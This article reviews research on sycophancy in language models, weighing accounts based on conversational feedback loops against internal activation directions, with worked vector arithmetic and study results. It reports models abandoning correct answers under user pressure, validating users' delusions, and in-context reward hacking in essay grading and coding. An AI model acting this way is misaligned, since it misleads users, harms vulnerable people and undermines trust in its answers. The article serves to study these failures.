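# Experiments that could separate loop-driven and representation-driven accounts of sycophancy in language models

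## What sycophancy, feedback loops and activation directions are

Sycophancy in a language model is agreeing with or deferring to the user when the evidence calls for correction or resistance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long the Rhine is, and the model correctly answers that it is about 1,230 kilometres. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. I'm sure it's 1,320." The model apologises, thanks the user for the correction and gives the length as 1,320 kilometres, even though the user offered no evidence for that figure.

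A change like this, from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects or suggests the wrong one, is a flip. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, turn it into a rate: of the conversations where the first answer was correct, the share where the second answer commits to something wrong. They put trivia questions to two small open models and followed each answer with one of four prewritten objections, such as bare doubt or a claim to expertise. Qwen2.5-1.5B flipped in 41.8% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. They kept a separate count of the cases where a model dropped its answer without settling on another, which happened 1.4% of the time in Qwen and 8.2% in Llama. The same objections did little good when the first answer was wrong: the models then reached the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. (That comparison is a bit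 unfair to the models, since there are many wrong answers to fall into and only one right one.)

Stronger models also change their answers when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and that an explicit false claim from the user changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one in 18% of trials.

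A changed answer is not always a fault, though. Suppose the user had pasted in an encyclopedia entry that gives 1,320 kilometres because a typesetter swapped two digits. A model that changed its answer to 1,320 would be wrong, but for a decent reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is true. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion with a three-part test. The user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or an objection; the response shifts towards the cue; and the shift makes the reasoning in the answer worse, for instance by dropping a correction that the user needed. The encyclopedia case meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the change is warranted.

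In practice, sycophancy is harder to distinguish from reasonable updating, because people who object are sometimes right, and even a bare objection carries a little information. *BASIL* (2025) criticizes studies that simply count changed answers, because the message meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by having the user object, without giving reasons, to answers they know are correct. Changed answers under those conditions are a reasonable measure of sycophancy, though they miss flattery and tactful omission, which can leave the answer unchanged.

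### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into one sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. This sequence is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. It also includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and any notes that the product retrieves from past conversations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prints an example of such a sequence, which ends with a user asking "Are you sure about that?"

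The model turns every token in the context into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its own result. The model then uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. A 200-token reply takes 200 passes, and the input to each pass includes every token already generated.

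The model learns its weights, the numbers in its layers, during training, and they are the same for every user and message. Activations are the vectors that the layers compute from a particular context. A conversation changes the activations but not the weights, so when the model gives way about the Rhine, its only link to its first answer is the text of that answer in the context. In a new chat with an empty history, it will most likely say 1,230 again.

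A model's weights are frozen if they stay the same throughout an experiment, but its behaviour can still change. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block (the standard building unit of these models) with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered weights. Text can therefore have some of the same effects as retraining, for as long as it stays in the context. A few research systems do rewrite their own weights as they read, including the one presented in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The ordinary chat models at issue in the dispute over sycophancy do not.

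### Two loops

"Feedback loop" can mean two different things here, and the difference matters a good deal.

The inner loop runs within one conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. The model's reply and the user's reaction both enter the context, and the model writes its next reply from all of it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a small version with no human in it. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited a college application essay and another graded it and gave advice, for five rounds with no change to the weights. The grader's scores rose and stayed high, while human readers gave the last drafts lower marks. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4, so the result shows that such a loop can drift but is little evidence of how far a current model would.

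The outer loop runs across many conversations and changes the weights. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. Developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher on the second model. This can reward agreement, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. *COBALT* (2026) makes the same distinction for code generation, separating exploits that a model learns through weight updates in training from exploits that appear during use without an update.

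From here on, "loop-driven" refers to the inner loop unless the outer loop is named. The outer loop doesn't really compete with either account. It may well explain why a model tends to give way, but the model could do so by building on its own concessions or through an internal component that a cue activates.

An experimenter studying the inner loop has to choose how to produce the user's messages. In a closed loop, each user message responds to the model's previous reply, so a person or a second model has to play the user. In a fixed replay, the experimenter writes the user's messages in advance and sends them regardless of how the model replies. Replay is easy to run and puts the same pressure on every model. However, *One Battle After Another* (2025) notes that scripted tests, though controlled, lose the influence of a model's earlier replies on where the conversation goes.

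In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replaying recorded user messages on a benchmark of how well models keep track of a user's changing requirements. They picked cases where one model had passed a scenario and another had failed it, each in its own closed loop. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of fails became passes. When the passing model received the messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of passes became fails. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received the user messages from its own earlier run, so recorded user messages reflect the model they were written in response to. The average pass rate hardly changed (35.0% under replay and 36.5% in the closed loop), so looking only at averages would have hidden this effect. The benchmark doesn't test sycophancy, but the same problem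 applies there, because objections written for a model that conceded early will seem out of place in a conversation where the model has held firm.

Fixed replay also cuts only half of the inner loop. The user no longer reacts, but the model's own replies still go into the context and can shape later replies.

### Directions, probes, steering and ablation

The rival, representation-driven account explains sycophancy through the model's activations, and its methods use simple vector arithmetic. Real activations have thousands of coordinates (8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B), but two are enough to show the method.

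Suppose a researcher records a model's activations just before each reply and sorts them by whether the reply was sycophantic. In this toy example, the average activation is (4, 5) for sycophantic replies and (1, 1) for the rest. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction, the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Here v is a sycophancy direction, meaning that its strength in the activations predicts or changes sycophantic replies. Several groups report finding such directions in real models.

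The strength of v in a new activation h is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For h = (5, 2.5), this is 5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 5. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Here it can be a threshold set at 3.9, the midpoint between the two averages' strengths of 6.4 and 1.4. Since 5 is above 3.9, the probe labels h sycophantic.

Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model writes. Ablation means removing the part of the activation that lies along the direction. This part, the projection of h on v, is the strength times the direction, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Subtracting it leaves (5, 2.5) − (3, 4) = (2, −1.5), which has zero strength along v. In general, ablation replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$.

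Steering and ablation are not interchangeable over a long conversation, although they can appear to be. For example, the activation might be (4, −0.5) at an early turn and (5, 2.5) at a later one.

| Activation | Strength along v | After subtracting 2v | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn, (4, −0.5) | 2 | (2.8, −2.1), strength 0 | (2.8, −2.1), strength 0 |
| Later turn, (5, 2.5) | 5 | (3.8, 0.9), strength 3 | (2, −1.5), strength 0 |

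Steering by a fixed amount and ablation have the same effect at the early turn, but at the later turn only ablation removes the growth since then.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran the full set of tests on one behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, though not on sycophancy. The behaviour was asking a clarifying question when the model could have answered, which it did on 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests. A probe on the activations just before the reply distinguished the two outcomes with 87% accuracy on requests it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows only that the information is present in the activations. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the replies, reached 72%, presumably because some requests are more ambiguous than others and any competent model's activations reflect that.

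Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. As Jalal-Kamali moved from a strong push against the direction to a strong push along it, the share of clarifying questions rose from 0% to 86%, with 40% at no push. The strongest push was about as large as the typical activation at that layer, so the 86% may overstate the direction's effect when the model runs without steering. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Removing the direction at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write it back in, cut the clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 when the halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. This control is needed because any interference with activations changes the text somewhat. It altered most of the replies but had little effect on the number of clarifying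 questions. Some clarifying questions remained after the real ablation, so the behaviour depends mostly, but not entirely, on the direction.

Probe results are particularly suspect when there are many coordinates and few examples. In a pilot with 52 conversations and 1,536 coordinates, Aamir and Adil found a direction that separated flips from held answers with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. On questions not used to find the direction, the score was 0.53.

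### The question

In a longer version of the Rhine conversation, the model might hold to 1,230 at first, concede two turns later that sources differ, and agree with the user by the sixth turn. This growing agreement could come from the interaction or from a component that was there at the start.

The loop-driven account attributes most of the sycophancy to accumulated interaction. Once the remark that sources differ is in the context and the user has seized on it, the next reply starts from a weaker position. The representation-driven account attributes the sycophancy to a specific internal component that was present before the conversation and acts once something cues it. On this account, the sixth message would have worked about as well as the second. Both accounts hold that the weights stayed fixed and the activations changed, so showing either does not distinguish between them.

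On a mediated account, the feedback loop produces sycophancy by shifting the model's activations along an internal direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give some reason to take this account seriously. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answers as a certain persona would, steered the activations at the same time, and measured how often the model answered in character. A formula in which text and steering each add to the same log-odds predicted the results at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. However, their contexts were lists of yes-or-no answers, with no user arguing back.

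## The loop-driven account

The argument for the loop-driven account starts from the fact that little except the text changes during a conversation. If the model defends 1,230 kilometres at the second turn and gives it up at the sixth, the difference must come from the text added in between, much of which the model wrote, or from chance, since the software picks each token partly at random.

In the Rhine conversation, the loop would run like this:

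1. The user objects, and the model's reply leans slightly towards the user. It keeps the figure of 1,230 but adds that sources differ.
2. The user reacts to that reply: "So you admit it's disputed."
3. The software adds both messages to the context.
4. The model computes its next reply from a conversation in which the assistant has already expressed doubt. A further concession is now a more likely continuation than it was at the start, and the user will react to that one too.

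*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in conversations with people who are paranoid or delusional. The chatbot validates a belief, the user becomes more convinced, and the stronger belief enters the context and shapes the next reply. They argue that studying the chatbot alone will miss the problem, because the escalation depends on both parties. Short scripted tests will miss it too, since some real conversations go on for days.

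Dohnány and colleagues also simulated the cycle, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini as the user and another as the chatbot. The user began by worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and the two then talked for ten turns. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Over 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after allowing for each speaker's own previous level. However, to imitate habits that a chatbot might develop over a long interaction, the researchers had instructed it to play one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia. Their instructions therefore built in part of what the loop is supposed to produce. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

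### Three versions of the account

The four steps don't specify which part of the context causes the sycophancy. At least three parts could, and an experiment that rules out one may not rule out the others.

In the pressure version, the effects of the user's messages add up, and the model's own replies matter little. The additive formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to lists of examples shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of conceding start at −4 and each objection adds 1. Over five objections, the chance of conceding rises from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The model looks steady and then seems to collapse, although every objection has the same weight. Bigelow and colleagues predict sudden changes of this kind as the context grows.

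Accumulated text does shift models' stated opinions in roughly this way. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, so a shift can occur without a user to argue with. But those texts presumably contained arguments, and changing position in response to an argument is not necessarily sycophancy.

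The self-copying version emphasizes the influence of the model's earlier replies. Once the assistant in the transcript has hedged, the model continues the pattern. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models relied too heavily on their own past replies in about 14% of turns in a sample of ordinary chats, for example by carrying an invented fact about a novel into later answers. In simulated conversations with distressed or delusional users, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that longer streaks of emotionally validating replies tended to be followed by less safe responses, with a correlation of about −0.33. The paper says each failure to challenge a delusion adds to a "narrative debt". That describes the self-copying version well, but the correlation could also arise because some conversations are harder than others throughout.

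In the approval version, the model treats the user's reactions as a score and shifts towards replies that score higher. This can happen without any change to the weights. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) shows that models improve at tasks when the context contains their past attempts and a numerical reward for each, with no advice on what to change. Thanks and irritation could plausibly serve as rewards too. If so, a user who warmly praises the model for every correction should make it *less* agreeable over time, which neither of the other versions obviously implies.

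### The essay experiment and its successors

The best-known early evidence for the approval version is an essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's grades for the essays it edited rose above those given by human readers. The experiment separated the effect of the model from the effect of the conversation.

Pan and colleagues began with 23 essays written by people. One copy of a model edited them over five rounds while a second copy advised it. Three kinds of rater scored the originals and the edited drafts from 1 to 10 with the same rubric. The online judge was the advising copy, which could see earlier rounds. The offline judge was the same model with no history, and it saw one essay at a time. The human raters also saw one essay at a time. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions of the same essay.

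The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, but the online judge's did not. With the same weights, GPT-3.5 gave the same draft a higher score when the context included the draft's revision history, so a preference for its own prose cannot alone explain the inflation. This is a clean demonstration of the inner loop. The inflation was mainly in depth, detail and style, where human readers' marks levelled off or fell. Readers agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving.

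The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three past rounds, which gives four combinations and 92 sequences of drafts per model. When both copies saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, since the mismatched pairs saw more history in total than the pairs with one round each.

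Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies have the same blind spots because they are the same model. Given the same history, they misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes an edit that is bad in exactly the way the judge overlooks. As the shared dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish author from judge also become a smaller part of the context. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly, and with 23 essays per combination they could easily have missed a smaller gap. It also applies only partly to chat, because a user and a chatbot share a transcript, but a person is not a second copy of the chatbot and should have different blind spots.

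The GPT-4 judge still gave higher scores than the human readers, but the readers' scores rose in the later drafts instead of falling. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less susceptible. Perhaps GPT-4's edits were better, which would also make the gap between the judge's and the readers' scores smaller, but two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

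Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The score improves but the real quality does not, and the model's weights stay the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that both this and reward hacking in training come from optimizing against a signal that represents the task badly. Later experiments have mostly replaced the inflated score with wrong or ill-informed feedback, which is closer to what a mistaken user would give.

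Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its answers on advice from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to conform to. The system did worse at the end than at the start on instruction following and question answering, and the loss on instruction following grew with every round. A user who is sure of a fact about the Rhine but hasn't looked it up is in much the same position as that judge.

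The coding experiments in *COBALT* show that models stronger than GPT-4 have the problem too. *COBALT* swapped the expected outputs of two test cases, so that a correct program would fail them, and reported one failed test to the model at each turn. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both abandoned correct programs, and for most of the six models tested, performance dropped most the first time they saw a result. After that, GPT-5 went back and forth, often undoing a bad change once a correct test result arrived. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily when all the tests were right. GPT-5's behaviour looks like a response to the latest message, while Claude's looks more like a loop in which errors compound.

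It is debatable how much of this is sycophancy. Test results are usually right, and the most common error for most models was to conclude that they had misread the problem, a sensible possibility to consider when a test fails. The training results are harder to explain this way. Reinforcement learning on coding problems raised the number of such errors in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, and adding examples with false test results to the training reduced it to 85. The outer loop can therefore make a model much more or much less responsive to the inner loop.

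### Chat logs from people with delusional beliefs

The essay and coding experiments have no human user in the loop. The main evidence on loops with a human user comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for which Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some of these users came to believe they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and all of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

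Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages and found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' replies. Their label is broad, and includes merely summarizing what the user has said (36.3% of chatbot messages) as well as telling users that their ideas have grand significance (37.5%). The sample is also far from typical. Most participants came through a support group or other channels for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that its successor, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic in a test with simulated users.

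A high rate of sycophancy doesn't show that a loop produced it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop itself in 390,447 messages from 19 users. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages did. They then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. The model has four pathways, because each speaker can influence both itself and the other.

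| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect shrinks by 78% with each chatbot turn. The chatbot's influence on itself shrinks by only 24%, so it builds up when delusional replies come close together. On average, this self-influence triples the odds that the next reply will endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. Of the three versions of the loop-driven account, these results fit self-copying best.

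To test for a two-way loop, they removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The fit became significantly worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters. The statistic is large partly because there were about 181,000 user messages; including the pathway improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.01 per message. More importantly, the comparison tests whether the chatbot influences the *user*. The one-way model still lets the user influence the chatbot and the chatbot influence itself, so its poorer fit is not evidence about why the chatbot agrees.

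The better fit also doesn't establish cause. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that earlier messages help to predict later ones, and that something else could be driving both. If a user spends an evening asking about a faster-than-light engine, with messages like "And the equations?" that don't themselves endorse anything, the chatbot's delusional replies will cluster in that evening. The model will show this as the chatbot influencing itself, even if the topic alone would have produced every one of those replies. A pasted instruction could have the same effect, and Moore and colleagues describe a user who pasted the same text into several conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The labelling model also saw the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so a mistake about one message could carry over to the next and make the influence seem more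 persistent than it was.

The logs also don't show the chatbot's activations. If a cue early in the conversation activated an internal component that stayed active while the cue remained in the context, the replies would show the same persistence. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to edit the chatbot's earlier replies and keep everything else the same.

### How a conversation can escalate around an unchanging chatbot

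More fundamentally, a conversation that gets worse doesn't show that the model has changed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot with constant sycophancy talking to a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told.

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out 50% confident in each. In each round, she states one of the claims, with probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then reports a piece of evidence. With a fixed probability π, it is sycophantic and picks or invents whatever best supports the claim she just stated. Otherwise, it reports a true piece of evidence chosen at random. The user assumes every report is honest and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability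 given new evidence.

Each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one claim or the other. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has received twelve more reports for it than for the true one. The loop arises because she chooses which claim to voice. If she happens to reach 60% confidence in the false claim, she voices it 60% of the time, the sycophantic replies support it 60% of the time, and her confidence tends to rise further.

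Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an honest chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. The share who did rose with π and reached half at π = 1, when the replies carry no information about the truth. As a control, they replaced the sycophantic replies with random ones, which are just as unreliable but don't depend on what the user says. At every value of π above zero, fewer users reached false certainty with the random replies, so unreliable information explains only part of the effect. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning users that it might be sycophantic both helped, but neither eliminated the problem. A chatbot restricted to true statements could still choose which truths to mention.

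This simulation shows what a loop can do, not how often real loops do it. Suppose the chatbot's probability of giving a sycophantic reply, π, is 0.6, which is within the range of 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models. An honest report favours the false claim 40% of the time. When the user's confidence in the false claim is 50%, the share of replies favouring it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 46%. When her confidence is 99%, the share is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.99, or 75%. The transcript would show the chatbot endorsing the false claim more and more often because the user's confidence had risen, even though its probability of giving a sycophantic reply had stayed at 60%.

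Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a related result with an equation for the user's belief. Let H be the log-odds that the user gives to the delusional view. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial bias either way,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H$$

Here r measures how strongly the user drifts back towards neutrality when left alone, and a, the strength of the loop, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes being flattered. When H is small, sinh H is almost equal to H, so a slight leaning grows if a is greater than 2r and fades if it is smaller. Suppose r is 0.5 and the chatbot's echo is 2. For a user whose liking for flattery is 0.4, a is 0.8 and the leaning fades. For a user at 0.8 talking to the same chatbot, a is 1.6 and the leaning grows until the user is about 85% confident. Ghosh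 and colleagues did not fit the equation to real conversations, so these numbers are only illustrative.

If an internal component responded in the same way to every cue, we would expect the chatbot to have a constant tendency toward sycophancy. Escalation alone is therefore not evidence against the representation-driven account. For the loop to produce the model's sycophancy, and not only the user's growing certainty, the model would have to give way more readily to the *same* message after a long exchange than after a short one.

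## The representation-driven account

A model can be sycophantic in its very first reply, before any loop has had time to run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models of roughly 7 billion parameters a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" in front of each. The user's answer was always wrong, and it came with no argument and no earlier conversation. The models still chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. (Some of these are questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so the figure overstates how much knowledge gave way.)

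The representation-driven account holds that training has left a component in the weights that pushes the answer towards whatever view the user states. On this account, if the model adopts the user's view about the Rhine only at the sixth turn, either the sixth message contained a stronger cue than the earlier ones or random token sampling caused the change.

A component that always pushes equally hard may not always change the answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 13 kinds of manipulation and separated the truth margin, which is how strongly the model favours the true answer before the manipulation, from manipulation sensitivity, which is how far the manipulation shifts it. Suppose a model favours the true distance, 1,230 kilometres, over 1,320 by 3 units of log-odds. A push of 4 units changes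 its answer, but the same push would not change its answer about a fact it favours by 6. Training affects both quantities. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, could make small models less robust but usually made large ones more robust.

### From the user's opinion to the answer

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) tied sycophancy in Llama-2-13B to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The best causal evidence now comes from *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which used activation patching. This means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes.

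Each question in the experiment had three versions. The first was plain, and the second added a wrong opinion from the user. The third had no opinion but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changed without any pressure from the user. The experiment used only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain version and wrongly in the version with the user's opinion.

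In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying the plain run's activations into the swapped-letter run restored the old letter only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. Copying them into the run with the opinion began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last position, from which the model will answer, several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

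A small set of early heads carries this information. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely lowered accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread across more heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same in each of three other tests, which used free-form trivia questions, opinions that described an answer without naming it, and opinions that came only after the model had already answered correctly. The last result fits well with the representation-driven account, which predicts that the component will work the same way in the second exchange as in the first. But two exchanges are too few to show how the heads behave in a long argument.

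Wang and colleagues examined the same Llama model with a logit lens, which shows what answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Around layer 19, the user's wrong answer began to score higher than the correct one. In their curves, the correct answer never scored clearly higher when the user had stated an opinion, so it may be more accurate to say that the opinion kept the model from using its knowledge than that it overrode what the model had learned, as they describe it. They also patched activations, which reduced sycophancy in one direction and induced it in the other. But they did this at layer 32, Llama's last, where the answer is nearly complete. Copying it across would change the output regardless of what had produced it, so Chen and colleagues' results from earlier layers are much better evidence.

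The user's statement itself seems to trigger sycophancy more than the user's authority does. When Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner or a professor, no model's agreement varied by more than 4.4 percentage points. Attributing the opinion to a third person instead of the user lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average.

Some heads appear to hold sycophancy back. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies heads in twelve open models that contribute both to agreeing with a user's factual error and to lying. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on facts went from 69% to 70%. Presumably these heads carry the information that the user's claim is false. Further training can apparently make a model much less sycophantic without removing them. The paper reports that sycophancy fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama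 3.3, but the shared heads were still there.

### Extracting a direction

Researchers usually extract a sycophancy direction from contrasting pairs, examples that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the model is sycophantic. They record the activation at the same layer and position in each and subtract one average from the other, as in the two-coordinate example earlier:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in S} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{j \in R} h_j$$

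Here S is the set of sycophantic examples, R is the set in which the model resists, $n_S$ and $n_R$ are their sizes, and each h is an activation. Another method is to train a probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, and use its weights w as the direction. The function σ converts any number into a probability.

A direction extracted by comparing two groups of replies also captures whatever else differs between them. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, extracted a direction from replies in which Llama-3-8B agreed or disagreed with the user, then tested it on both sides of 25 topics. On some topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering with the direction cut agreement on these topics from 93% to 9%. But it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by about a fifth, so the direction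 partly represented disagreement in general. Testing only false statements would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with them even without steering.

The timing of the recorded activations also matters. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on conversations that included the model's second answer, and reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma-3-4B. The sycophantic answers contained phrases like "My apologies", so a probe can score well just by detecting an apology. To show that a component was active before the model gave in to the user, researchers have to record activations at the end of the user's message.

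Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The direction it finds can still fail the steering test, which checks whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, or the ablation test, which checks whether the behaviour depends on it.

### What steering has achieved

Genadi and colleagues asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions, and then expressed doubt about each answer. They steered the models with probe directions in three places: the attention heads; the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. The table shows the share of correct first answers that became wrong.

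| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best, even though probes on the residual stream were extremely accurate. In Llama, steering the heads in a random direction produced about a third of the improvement, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the heads in any direction. The gains were smaller on other question sets. On general exam questions, steering reduced Llama's flips from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as the written instruction did.

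Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) report much larger reductions in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. Their prompts quoted one or two fictional experts who endorsed a wrong answer. For each sycophantic reply, they found the five tokens that contributed most to the model's choice, blanked them out, and recorded how the activation at the end of the prompt changed. They used the average change as the steering vector. They tested it on five models with six prompt layouts each, and sycophancy fell in all 30 configurations, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%.

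That final figure is suspicious because four of the five models ended up between 24.3% and 25.3% in their best configuration, and a model picking one of the four letters at random would score 25%. Nguyen and colleagues tested every question with each of its three wrong answers as the experts' claim, so a model that ignored the experts and got 60% of the questions right would match the claim only about 13% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the convergence as a sign that steering suppresses deference, but it could equally mean that steering stopped the models from answering sensibly. They also built the vector and chose its strength using prompts from the evaluation set.

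In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared a vector targeting sycophancy, extracted from about 2,000 labelled pairs, with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, that other researchers had made without any sycophancy data. They tested the vectors on questions from a survey of philosophers, with the user stating a position on each. The role vectors achieved on average 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, even though they were nearly perpendicular to it. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also lowered sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Gemma barely responded to random vectors, so its result is more convincing. If steering a model in several unrelated directions makes it less agreeable, then lowering sycophancy with any one of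 them is weak evidence that the model's own sycophancy depends on that direction.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* makes the most specific claim about location, that sycophancy in ten of eleven open models depends on a single MLP weight matrix. A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. When Noël reduced this matrix's strongest stretching, sycophancy fell by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying that stretching raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. The increase is stronger evidence, because many kinds of damage could make a model agree less often, but few would make it agree more. The edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights.

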